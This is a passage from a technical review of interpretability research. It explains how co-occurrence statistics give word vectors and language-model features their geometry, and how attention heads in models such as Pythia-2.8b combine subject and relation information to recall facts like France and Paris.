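Prieto and colleagues trained their autoencoder to reproduce its input, a bag of words with no word order or grammar. They also trained a small transformer on WikiText-103, and it also developed clusters and a circle of months, but at each position it had to list the words that had appeared so far. Both tasks require the network to retain which words were present, whereas an ordinary language model predicts the next word and can discard anything that doesn't help with the prediction.

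Using 20 records per sample also affects the results. With longer samples, a linear decoder could reproduce more of the network's output, and fewer principal components accounted for 95% of the variation in the data. It isn't clear what length of text would best match the conditions inside a language model.

Another limit is that the network uses the same vectors to write and read. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) examined this constraint in sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model. For each pair of features, the paper multiplied the cosine between their directions by the average product of their values. In the most constrained autoencoders, with shared vectors, fixed lengths and no bias, features that were often strongly active together had nearly perpendicular directions. Separate reading vectors allowed more of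 these pairs to have a positive cosine.

If the same holds for other networks, shared vectors probably didn't cause the clusters. But these features came from the autoencoders, and the language model's own features may differ. Costa and Tolooshams also warn that a positive product only shows that two components reinforce each other, which doesn't by itself make the reconstruction more accurate.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that co-occurrence shapes real language models. It starts from the observation that how often two months appear together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. In a table of these co-occurrences, each row has the same pattern as the row above, shifted by one month. The principal components of any table like this are sine and cosine waves. When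 co-occurrence falls smoothly with distance, the two strongest components complete one cycle a year, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

Karkada and colleagues proved this for word embeddings, which are vectors learned only from which words appear near each other. The predicted shapes also closely matched the internal representations of large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry. The extended theory correctly predicted two interleaved circles for the major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, with an average cosine of 0.98 between the predicted and learned chord vectors.

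How often two concepts occur together is not enough to predict how similar their directions will be. Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence between any two months from the statistics and recomputed the embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the seasons and each month still co-occurs with them in its own pattern. France and Paris could likewise have similar directions because both appear with "French" and "Seine", even in a collection of texts where they never appear together.

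The theory also gives a rough map of the US states from co-occurrence alone, since texts tend to mention nearby states together. We therefore can't tell from a map in a language model whether the model learned coordinates as values or picked up the layout from co-occurrence.

These results answer much of the objection to superposition. Features with one direction each can form clusters and circles, and the data largely determine which features are near each other. A circle alone therefore doesn't show that the day of the week is a single two-dimensional feature, which is how Engels and colleagues treat it. The objection is still right that a list of features is incomplete without their correlations, and superposition alone doesn't supply them. We also can't tell whether a model uses a shape just from knowing where the shape comes from.

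When models add months, they seem to use the circle for only part of the calculation. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Four months from January is". They moved the model's representation of the starting month to another point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the models were getting the starting month from the circle.

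But the models may find the answer by adding numbers rather than by moving around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism it uses for ordinary addition, and later converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the internal result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. At the position where the model adds the numbers, the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until several layers after the addition.

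## Countries and capitals in word vectors

In word embeddings, also called word vectors, the direction from France to Paris is roughly the same as the direction from Italy to Rome. The vectors for a country and its capital also share a component. Reusing this component saves dimensions, but in a different way from superposition.

### Learning vectors by predicting nearby words

The best-known word vectors come from the skip-gram method. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues trained it on about a billion words of news. The method predicts which words appear within a few positions of each word in the text. Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the central word and one for when it is a neighbour. The dot product of a central vector and a neighbour vector determines the predicted probability of that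 pair.

Computing exact probabilities would require comparing against all 692,000 words in the vocabulary at every step. Mikolov and colleagues used a task that needs less computation, called negative sampling, in which the method only has to distinguish a real neighbour from a few random words. If "Seine" appears near "Paris", training increases the dot product of those two vectors and decreases the dot product of "Paris" with a random word such as "teapot". They also skipped many occurrences of very common words, because "France" near "Paris" is more informative than "France" near "the".

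Mikolov and colleagues trained 1,000-dimensional word vectors without labeling any words as countries or capitals. When they plotted the vectors along their first two principal components, the lines from countries to their capitals were nearly parallel. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gave a vector closer to "Paris" than to any other word. Adding the vectors for "Vietnam" and "capital" gave a vector closest to "Hanoi", with "Ho Chi Minh City" second.

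*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), an earlier paper by the same group, includes the example in which Paris minus France plus Italy gives Rome. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. A single offset such as Paris minus France therefore contains much that is specific to that pair.

### A shared component and a role

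If the offsets were exactly parallel and equally long, three numbers would be enough for two countries and their capitals:

| Word | French | Italian | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Italy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rome | 0 | 1 | 1 |

France and Paris share a "French" component and differ only by a role component, which is the same for every capital. Paris minus France leaves this role component, (0, 0, 1), and adding it to Italy gives Rome. France and Paris have similar directions, with a cosine of 0.71. Paris and Rome have a cosine of 0.5 because they share the role component, and France and Italy are at right angles.

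For 200 countries and their capitals, this scheme needs 201 directions, 200 for the nations and one for the role. Giving each of the 400 words its own direction would take 400. The difference grows with every relation that works the same way. Adding the 200 adjectives "French", "Italian" and so on would need only one more direction.

A theorem in *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations* (Quigley, 2026) confirms that word vectors need at least 201 dimensions for a linear map to read every nation and the role exactly. The theorem uses a table of ones and zeros with one column per word and one row per yes-or-no property. The minimum number of dimensions is the rank of this table with a row of ones added, where the rank is the largest number of linearly independent rows. Here the table has 200 rows for the nations and one for "is a capital". The row of ones is the sum of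 the nation rows, so the rank stays at 201. If the readings can include a constant, the minimum falls to 200.

At the minimum of 201, the parallelograms are unavoidable. If the properties in a combination of words all cancel, the vectors must cancel too. In Paris − France − Rome + Italy, the "French", "Italian" and "capital" entries all cancel, so the offset from France to Paris must equal the offset from Italy to Rome.

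Under this scheme, it is harder to read whether a word is Paris. No linear map can return exactly 1 for Paris and 0 for France, Italy and Rome, because the offset from France to Paris equals the offset from Italy to Rome, so the output must change by the same amount in both cases. However, adding the values for "French" and "capital" and subtracting 1 gives 1 for Paris, 0 for France and Rome, and −1 for Italy. A linear classifier with a threshold of 0.5 can therefore identify Paris, and applying a ReLU would give exactly 1 for Paris and 0 for the other words.

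### How this differs from superposition

Superposition could also fit 400 features into 201 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.07. It works for unrelated features, as long as they are sparse.

The shared-component scheme depends on a regularity in the words rather than on sparsity. It couldn't compress 400 unrelated words, because they would have no components in common. But nation and role can be read from it without interference. The table has three features in three dimensions, so it involves no superposition by the definition used here. The vectors for "France" and "Paris" overlap because the words share a property.

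A model can combine the two methods by storing 201 components as nearly orthogonal directions in a space with fewer than 201 dimensions, alongside thousands of other features. Neither the guess by Chughtai and colleagues that France and Paris are together in superposition nor a cosine of 0.71 between the two words' vectors would be enough to determine which of these possibilities is correct.

Sharing components causes a different problem when a model adds the vectors for several words together. France plus Rome and Paris plus Italy both give (1, 1, 1), so no method can tell from the sum alone which country the capital belongs to. A transformer partly avoids this because it keeps a separate residual stream for each token, but the problem could matter wherever attention heads combine information about several countries or cities at one token.

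### Deriving parallel offsets from word counts

Researchers have tried for years to explain why counting neighbouring words produces this geometry. An earlier paper, *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), proved its main result only for vectors that reproduce the co-occurrence statistics exactly. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) starts from the attributes of words and shows that the result holds despite a lot of noise.

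Their argument uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(i, j) = log[P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]

They assume that each word has a list of attributes and that every attribute affects the word's neighbours independently. The ratio inside the logarithm is then a product with one factor per attribute, so PMI is a sum with one term per attribute. Paris and France have the same nation and differ only in role. For any third word w, the nation terms cancel:

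PMI(Paris, w) − PMI(France, w) = (a term that depends only on the roles)

Rome and Italy are also a capital and its country, so the difference between their vectors is the same as the difference between the vectors for Paris and France. If "mayor" is three times as strongly associated with Paris as with France, it must also be three times as strongly associated with Rome as with Italy.

Now suppose that the dot product of any two word vectors equals their PMI. The combination Paris − France − Rome + Italy then has a dot product of zero with every word vector. Because the combination is made up of word vectors, its dot product with itself is also zero. It must therefore be the zero vector, so the offsets Paris − France and Rome − Italy are equal.

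Korchinski and colleagues show that d attributes with two values each need at most d + 1 dimensions, and note that the result extends easily to attributes with more values. With one attribute for 200 nations and another for two roles, the same reasoning again gives 201 dimensions. The argument applies to skip-gram because such models learn the strongest patterns in a table close to the PMI table. Karkada and colleagues also build on this result.

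The parallel offsets remain even if the related words never appear together, as with the circle of months. Korchinski and colleagues set the table's entries to zero for all pairs of words that differ only in one given attribute, which corresponds to deleting every co-occurrence of France with Paris, Italy with Rome and so on. With eight attributes and 256 words, this changes 256 of the table's 65,536 entries, too few to disturb its strongest patterns. When they tested the prediction on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, removing the co-occurrences of these pairs barely reduced accuracy on a standard set of 19,544 analogies.

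The derivation is only as good as its assumption that attributes act independently. Paris minus France may include something about fashion, and Rome minus Italy something about the Vatican. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate how much such specifics matter in a small linear network with two binary concepts, which they call shape and colour. They measure the cosine between the shape offset for red objects and the shape offset for blue ones. At the end of training, it is

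α = (1 − √(ν₁ν₂)) / (1 + √(ν₁ν₂))

where ν₁ and ν₂ measure how strong the specifics of each combination are, compared with shape itself, in the network's inputs and in its targets. If both are 1/4, the cosine is 0.6. It reaches 1 only if the inputs or the targets have no such specifics. In a deep image network that Yang and colleagues trained, the cosine rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. A lower cosine also makes a linear probe for shape less accurate on blue objects if its training examples were all red. By the same logic, a probe for "is a capital" that learned from European capitals might do worse in Asia.

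### What analogy scores measure

The most accurate 300-dimensional vectors tested by Mikolov and colleagues solved 61% of the analogies. Scores like this make the offsets seem more regular than they are, because the search for the answer excludes the three input words.

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, put the input words back among the possible answers, using skip-gram vectors trained on web pages and Wikipedia. The word nearest the result was then the starting word in 93% of cases, so Italy plus the difference between Paris and France would usually give Italy instead of Rome.

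Simpler methods that ignore part of the analogy can also do well. With the input words again excluded, the full arithmetic had an average accuracy of 60%. Adding two words without subtracting the third, such as adding Paris to Italy without subtracting France, scored 31%, and taking the nearest neighbour of one word, such as Italy, scored 24%. For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone was right 70% of the time, and moving in the opposite direction from the offset was still right 45% of the time. The full arithmetic beat these simpler methods in every category, so the offset contributes something.

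Linzen also reversed the questions. A consistent offset should work equally well in both directions, but accuracy on common capitals was 90% from capital to country and only 53% from country to capital. For US cities and their states, reversing the questions reduced accuracy from 69% to 17%. That drop is less surprising because many cities belong to the same state. If adding the same offset to the vectors for Chicago and Springfield produced the vector for Illinois, the two cities would have the same vector.

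Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, reply that these are faults of the test and don't show that the regularities are missing. They split the score for Rome into three parts:

Italy · Rome + (Paris − France) · (Rome − Italy) + (Paris − France) · Italy

Only the middle part compares the offsets. The first part, the similarity between a country and its own capital, is the largest. The shared-component account predicts this similarity, since Italy and Rome should both have an "Italian" component, but the similarity isn't evidence for a common role direction.

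Offsets can be parallel even when countries are paired with the wrong capitals. If all the countries lie in one region of the space and all the capitals in another, the offset from any country to any capital has a similar direction, including the one from France to Beijing. Fournier and colleagues therefore compare true pairs with shuffled ones. Their pairing consistency score is the chance that the offsets of two true pairs are more parallel than those of two shuffled pairs, so 0.5 means that correct pairing makes no difference. They report averages for broad groups of relations. The "encyclopedic" group includes capitals, but also relations such as animals and their sounds, and the "inflectional" group contains grammatical changes such as plurals.

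| Word vectors | Mean cosine between encyclopedic offsets | Pairing consistency, encyclopedic | Pairing consistency, inflectional |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (skip-gram) | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.851 |
| GloVe | 0.255 | 0.623 | 0.860 |
| Numberbatch | 0.251 | 0.674 | 0.924 |
| GPT-2 token embeddings | 0.071 | 0.513 | 0.651 |

GloVe learns from co-occurrence counts, while Numberbatch also uses a database of facts. All the scores are above chance, so the vectors do encode some regularities, but the margin is small for encyclopedic relations. Shuffling the pairs in word2vec lowers the mean cosine only from 0.198 to 0.170, which suggests that most of the parallelism comes from the two groups of words occupying different regions. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) also accepts that word vectors encode real regularities, but rejects the analogy test as a measure of them.

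A mean cosine of about 0.2 is far from what the 201-dimensional scheme would give. If the parts of the offsets that are specific to each pair are unrelated, the common direction accounts for only about a fifth of an offset's squared length. That share may be higher for capitals than for the group as a whole, but the rest of each offset would still need dimensions of its own. Quigley's experiments with GloVe and word2vec vectors are consistent with this. A linear classifier could separate most properties perfectly, but none could be read exactly.

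### Capitals inside transformers

GPT-2's token embeddings hardly pair countries with capitals, as the last row of the table shows, but its later layers can still use an offset. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland and converted the residual stream into a predicted word after every layer. In the middle layers, the top prediction was "Poland". At layer 19, the MLP added a vector to the stream, and the prediction changed to "Warsaw".

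Merullo and colleagues then saved that vector and used it in prompts unrelated to capitals, such as a repeating list of "table", "mug", "free" and "China". When they replaced the outputs of the MLPs in the last six layers with the vector, the top prediction changed from "China" to "Beijing". Those MLPs could not have supplied "Beijing", because their own outputs had been removed. Much of what distinguishes Beijing from other capitals must already have been in the residual stream, as the shared-component account predicts.

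Across 248 countries and territories, the vector raised the correct capital from about tenth place to third on average, but to first in only 21.3% of cases. It had no real effect in about 37% of cases, and for Armenia the model predicted Vienna. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had learned only weak links between less common countries and their capitals. They found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, the kind that a single offset can represent.

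A vector that isn't an offset between word vectors can also make a model name capitals. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) added a country-capital vector to GPT-J while it continued ordinary sentences. After "A couple of years ago I visited Belarus, and I was", the model normally wrote about Soviet-era typewriters, but with the vector it wrote "in Minsk". The vector may cause later layers to look up the capital, so this result is weaker evidence that the offsets between countries' and capitals' word vectors are parallel.

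Direct searches for parallelograms have had mixed results. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, asked people to rate thousands of analogies, covering relations such as cause and effect. The closer an analogy came to a parallelogram in GloVe, the better people rated it, with a standardised effect of 0.193. The effect was only 0.033 to 0.094 in the internal representations of four large language models. The models produced analogies that people liked, but showed little sign of doing so by completing parallelograms.

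Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for parallelograms among sparse-autoencoder features from the language model Gemma-2-2b. They computed the differences between pairs of feature directions and grouped similar differences together, but found mostly noise. This result is hard to interpret because an autoencoder with separate features for "Austrian" and "capital" might have no single Vienna feature to serve as a corner of a parallelogram.

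Li and colleagues next examined the model's own activations for words with known relations. The activations for Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern did not form a clear shape at first, partly because one of the strongest directions reflected word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the others. After they removed such directions, the vectors from the two countries to their capitals became nearly parallel. However, they chose which directions to remove using a method designed to make the vectors within each relation similar, so a fairer test would use pairs that played no part in that choice.

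In the same model, Li and colleagues found a looser but much clearer pattern. They grouped about 16,000 features once by how often the features were active in the same 256-token stretches of text, and once by the cosines between their directions. The two groupings agreed far more than expected by chance. For example, features for code and mathematics were active together and lay in the same part of the space. Co-occurrence therefore predicts roughly where a feature lies in this model, even though exact parallelograms are hard to find.

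Parallel offsets between countries and capitals are easier to detect after transforming the model's activations with weights from some of its attention heads. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used heads in Llama-2-7b that copy the meaning of an earlier word instead of its spelling. They summed the matrices by which 80 such heads read and write, and applied the result to the activations for place names. They then tested sums such as Athens minus Greece plus China, which should give Beijing. The nearest neighbour was correct in 47% of cases with the raw activations and in 80% after the transformation. For capitals, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model itself when given five examples.

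This test avoids two of the earlier problems. Feucht and colleagues chose the heads because they copy meanings, not because they improve analogies, and they left the input words in the search. However, the search was easier in another way, because it covered only the words in each task and not a whole vocabulary. Keeping only the 256 strongest of the transformation's 4,096 dimensions did not reduce accuracy. So the regular part of the geometry occupies a small share of the residual stream, and measurements on the whole stream mix it with spelling, word length and everything else the model stores about a word.

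## Attention heads that write "France" and "Paris" together

When the language model Pythia-2.8b completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", one of its attention heads raises the score of "Paris" slightly more than that of "France". The model still answers "France", because other components favour countries. Chughtai and colleagues found several heads that raise such pairs together, so they guessed that the model stores the pairs together in superposition. Their results show that a country and its capital share components, but not how close their directions are.

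### How much one head adds to a word's score

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A token whose logit is higher than another's by d is eᵈ times as likely, so only the differences between logits matter. The logit of token t is the dot product of its output vector uₜ with the final residual stream at the last position, after normalisation has rescaled the stream.

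An attention head adds to that stream in three steps. It gives each token in the prompt a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It multiplies each token's residual stream by a learned matrix M. Then it adds up the results in proportion to the weights and writes the sum to the last position. If token k has weight aₖ and residual stream zₖ, the head's output is

o = a₁Mz₁ + a₂Mz₂ + …

Because the final stream is a sum of such outputs, each component's contribution to the logit of token t is uₜ · o. This method is known as *direct logit attribution*. Chughtai and colleagues extended it by splitting a head's contribution by source token:

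uₜ · o = a₁(uₜ · Mz₁) + a₂(uₜ · Mz₂) + …

They could then tell how much of a head's contribution to "France" came from the subject, "The Eiffel Tower", and how much from the relation, "is in the country of". The method leaves out any effect a head has by changing what later layers do. It also counts contributions that later layers cancel.

### Four kinds of contribution

Chughtai and colleagues wrote 106 prompts by hand for ten relations, such as the sport a person plays, the capital of a country and the maker of a product. They kept only prompts for which the right answer had one of the model's ten highest logits. They also avoided prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which both "Paris" and "France" complete correctly.

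They sorted the heads by where their contribution to the right answer came from:

- *Subject heads* get more than ten times as much of it from the subject as from the relation. They raise facts about the subject whatever the prompt asks. For example, one of them raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country.
- *Relation heads* get more than ten times as much from the relation. They raise many possible answers, such as a range of countries, and mostly ignore the subject.
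- *Mixed heads* get a substantial amount from both.

The MLPs at the last position act much like relation heads. They raise many possible answers without favouring the right one.

The table shows how much each kind contributed to the right answer's logit across all the prompts. It omits several components that lowered that logit. The last column shows how much the loss rose on "is in the country of" prompts when Chughtai and colleagues removed a kind's direct contribution. They left its effects on later layers in place, because later components partly compensate when a head is removed entirely.

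| Component | Share of the right answer's logit | Increase in loss on country prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 18% | 250% |
| Relation heads | 24% | 710% |
| Mixed heads | 27% | 375% |
| MLPs | 30% | 207% |

The intact model's loss on country prompts was 0.51, or a probability of about 60% for the right answer. Removing the relation heads' direct contribution raised the loss to about 4.1, or a probability under 2%. The model therefore relies heavily on heads that don't use the subject.

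Chughtai and colleagues call this way of computing *additive* because several different contributions each raise the right answer's score, and their sum is more reliable than any one of them. Their example is checking whether a number is divisible by 6. One part of a network adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is above zero only for multiples of 6, although neither part tests for divisibility by 6.

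### Why the model answers "France"

The additive account explains how the model can answer correctly even though some heads hardly distinguish France from Paris. The next table shows what two important heads contributed on the Eiffel Tower prompt. L26H8 means head 8 in layer 26. The vocabulary has separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space, so the table gives the higher of the two values for each word.

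| Head | Word | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L26H8 | Paris | 1.952 | 0.086 | 2.038 |
| L26H8 | France | 1.815 | 0.086 | 1.901 |
| L23H22 | Paris | 1.081 | 0.347 | 1.427 |
| L23H22 | France | 1.176 | 0.416 | 1.589 |

On its own, L26H8 would make "Paris" about 15% more likely than "France", and L23H22 would make "France" more likely by a similar margin. Together they boost both words almost equally, adding about 3.47 to "Paris" and 3.49 to "France".

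The relation heads favour countries. The most important one for this prompt raised the scores of words such as "territory" and "countries", followed by England, the Netherlands, France and Germany. "Paris" isn't among the 50 or so tokens that Chughtai and colleagues list for it. The MLPs also raised the scores of countries, but most of all Niger, Burkina Faso and Georgia.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these contributions can produce the right answer:

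| Word | From the subject | From the relation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3.5 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Belgium | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Paris | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

France comes first because it is the only one of the three that scores highly on both counts. The order is the same as in Pythia-2.8b, where France came first, Belgium second and Paris third. Europe was 13th, China 14th and Germany 15th.

Belgium's position suggests that some components respond to more than the exact facts about the Eiffel Tower. The two most important relation heads both raised Germany more than Belgium, so something else must have put Belgium ahead. Heads that read "Eiffel Tower" and raised words related to France in general may have done this, though the MLPs could also be responsible.

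Other heads raise related words in the same way. Chughtai and colleagues applied a subject head's matrix directly to the model's representation of a subject to see what the head extracts. L17H2 returned "Paris", "France" and "London" for the Eiffel Tower, "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum, and "USA" and "Chicago" for Michael Jordan. L16H20 returned "basketball" and "NBA" for Jordan, and "soccer", "FIFA" and "MLS" for David Beckham.

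The model doesn't need to separate France from Paris when it reads the subject, because the relation can separate them later. Chughtai and colleagues suspect that a linear method couldn't handle such pairs, but suggest that this later separation might be enough.

### Adding up evidence or selecting a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, had described recall as more selective. In their account, early MLPs add many facts about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token. Information about the relation then moves to the last token of the prompt, where attention heads use it to extract the requested fact from the subject.

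They tested this on about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 and GPT-J. When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the relation in earlier layers reduced the probability by 35% to 45%.

They also converted the output of each attention layer into tokens. For 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J, the model's answer was the top token in at least one layer. In the subject's representation, that answer had an average rank of about 1,000, so attention did more than pass on the most prominent fact.

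These results also fit the additive account. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so subject heads and relation heads may already have combined within the layer. Looking only at the top token also reveals little about related facts. A layer that ranked France first would count as having extracted France, even if Paris were a close second.

A better test is whether a head extracts different facts about the same subject when the relation in the prompt changes. Chughtai and colleagues found that subject heads mostly extract the same facts regardless of the relation. In a handful of cases, all involving countries, the relation changed how strongly a head attended to the subject. L17H2, for example, attends more to the subject when the answer should be a country or a city.

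But changing a head's attention can't make it favour France over Paris if both come from the same token. In the formula above, the weight aₖ multiplies everything the head extracts from token k, so doubling aₖ doubles the contributions to both words. Selecting between them would take another head, a later layer or a change in what the token represents. The next section describes small transformers that learn to select a fact by gating.

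Chughtai and colleagues found the same three types of head in GPT2-XL, GPT-J and the larger Pythia-6.9b. In Pythia-6.9b, however, some relation heads also favoured the right answer. One raised the score for "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation. It stopped distinguishing between the players when the researchers blocked the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, so information about the player must have reached those tokens earlier. Larger models may therefore combine the subject and the relation more than Pythia-2.8b does.

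Studies of newer models support parts of both accounts. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, split the output of attention heads by source token in three Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model. They trained linear probes to tell which of five relations a text expressed. The probes were right about 90% of the time with the heads' contributions from all tokens, and about 65% of the time with only the contributions from the subject's last token.

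That drop would be expected if most of the information about the relation comes from outside the subject. But the result is still above the 20% that guessing would give, so what heads extract from the subject varies with the relation. The heads may be selecting facts, or the probes may be detecting the type of subject, since some relations, such as having children, apply to people but not to rivers.

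*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) gives clearer evidence that models do both. It studies how four open-weight models recall facts that depend on the year. On one route, the model adapts the subject's representation to the year in the prompt, and the relation changes how much each head reads from that representation. On the other, the last position reads the year directly, and MLPs there turn it into a preference for the right answer. The models use both routes for most prompts, and the routes' contributions add up.

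Models also differ in how they load facts onto the subject. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) confirmed that early MLPs matter most for this in GPT models, but found that early attention layers matter more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model based on Qwen.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for sets of layers that could process a subject well enough for the model to recall a fact, but not if any layer in the set was removed. For most facts, they found at least two such sets. Finding a component that handles a fact therefore doesn't show that the fact is stored only there.

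### What a shared head shows

To find out whether the directions for France and Paris overlap, one would have to measure the angles both between the two words' output vectors and between the directions that the head reads from the subject's residual stream.

L26H8's contributions to "France" and "Paris" are consistent with almost any angle between the two output vectors. Suppose both vectors have length 1. If the head wrote only along the "Paris" vector, the cosine between the two would have to be about 0.93 to explain the contribution to "France". If the vectors were at right angles, the head could produce the same contributions by writing 2.04 along the "Paris" vector and 1.90 along the "France" vector.

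The most important relation head for the Eiffel Tower prompt had "France" among its top tokens but not "Paris". For a prompt asking for the capital of England, the most important relation head had "Paris" among its top 50 tokens but not "France". The model can therefore raise either word without raising the other nearly as much. This means the two words don't share a single direction at the output, though their output vectors could still be fairly close.

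If they are close, a head that raises one word will tend to raise the other, even if it reads nothing about the second. L26H8 fits this explanation. On the same prompt about the Taj Mahal, it added 0.21 to "Paris" and 0.19 to both "French" and "France". These values are about a tenth of those for the Eiffel Tower, but the ratio of "Paris" to "France" is nearly the same (1.09 compared with 1.07). A head that wrote along a single "French" direction, overlapping with all three words, would produce this pattern.

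Such a direction needn't involve superposition. The vectors for "France" and "Paris" can overlap because they share a "French" component, as the previous section showed. A head that wrote only this component would raise the logits of both words, even in a model with a separate dimension for every component.

What the head reads from the subject is harder to determine. L26H8 might read one feature for France and another for Paris, or a single feature for French landmarks. Testing it on the Eiffel Tower can't distinguish these possibilities because the tower is in both Paris and France. Mont Saint-Michel, which is in France but far from Paris, would be a better test. If the head raised "Paris" just as much for Mont Saint-Michel, it would probably be reading something about France in general.

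Heads may also raise related words because they respond to broad categories. Chughtai and colleagues ran 10,000 more prompts through the model and listed the tokens that each head raised most. For L23H22, these were mainly countries, languages and nationalities. The list for L26H8 was more varied and included "Dutch", "Brazilian", "Barcelona" and "UCLA". L18H25 seems to specialise in transport and consumer goods, but it also contributes to prompts about sport, perhaps because words such as "golf" and "track" belong to both.

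Geva and colleagues found similar mixtures in the weights of GPT-2. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least 10% of the prompts, and their weights linked hundreds of pairs of words. One of these heads linked "Korea" to "Seoul", "Haiti" to "Haitian" and "Dublin" to "Irish". It appears to connect words from the same nation, and sometimes from neighbouring ones, since it also linked "Vietnamese" to "Thai". It doesn't seem to have separate mechanisms for capitals, countries and nationalities.

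Some heads are even more general. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) traces how a model completes "The capital of France is". Seven heads attend to the country and make its capital a more likely output. Four of them also take part in tasks unrelated to geography, including predicting which person's name comes next. Sharing a head is therefore not enough to show that two concepts are stored together, because by that standard capitals and people's names would be stored together too.

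A small model may have too few attention heads for each relation to have its own. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) estimates from the weights alone which relations each head implements, such as country to capital. In smaller models, a single head tends to implement more relations. A shortage of heads could therefore explain why France and Paris share a head in Pythia-2.8b, even if their directions are well separated.

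Chughtai and colleagues originally looked for superposition among the heads. For example, a model might extract three kinds of fact with two heads by using each head alone for one kind and both together for the third. For this to work, which heads extract facts from the subject would have to depend on the relation. They found too little dependence on the relation in Pythia-2.8b to support the idea.

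### Superposition in real language models

Chughtai and colleagues cite *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that superposition exists in language models. Gurnee and colleagues applied sparse probes, linear classifiers that can use only a few neurons, to seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their clearest evidence for superposition comes from compound words such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts.

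Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons in the early layers that responded to a compound word but also to a large number of unrelated phrases. Three such neurons in one layer responded to "social security". None identified it reliably alone, but their summed activation separated it almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers checked. The neurons had few other phrases in common, so only "social security" activated all three strongly.

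Neurons that respond to several things can occur without superposition, because a model with no more features than neurons could still spread each feature over several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have too many features for this to be the explanation. GPT-3, for example, has about five million neurons and has probably learned the names of more people than that. They also found that single neurons identified compound words better than random combinations of neurons did, so neurons are not just an arbitrary way of dividing up the activation space.

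This is good evidence that language models use superposition, but it concerns features that never occur together. A token can't complete both "social security" and "prime factors". France and Paris are the opposite case, and Gurnee and colleagues explain why the difference matters by distinguishing two kinds of interference:

- *Alternating interference* occurs when only one of two overlapping features is present, and the model has to avoid detecting the other. A threshold can often deal with this, because the false reading is weaker than a true one.
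- *Simultaneous interference* occurs when both are present, and the model has to avoid reading either as stronger than it is. This is harder to correct. The model has to treat a medium reading, from one feature alone, the same as a high reading from both, while still rejecting a low one.

Toy models seem to avoid superposition between features that often occur together, which would often interfere with each other. This is only weak evidence against the guess that France and Paris overlap, because the small networks described earlier did give correlated features nearby directions when space was short.

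Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that suggest another explanation for pairs such as "basketball" and "NBA". Some neurons responded to most words connected with a particular sport, though they had first seemed to detect only the names of its athletes. The one for hockey seemed to respond to Canada instead. Pythia-2.8b might likewise have one broad basketball feature that raises both words, in which case there would be no separate features to store together at that point.

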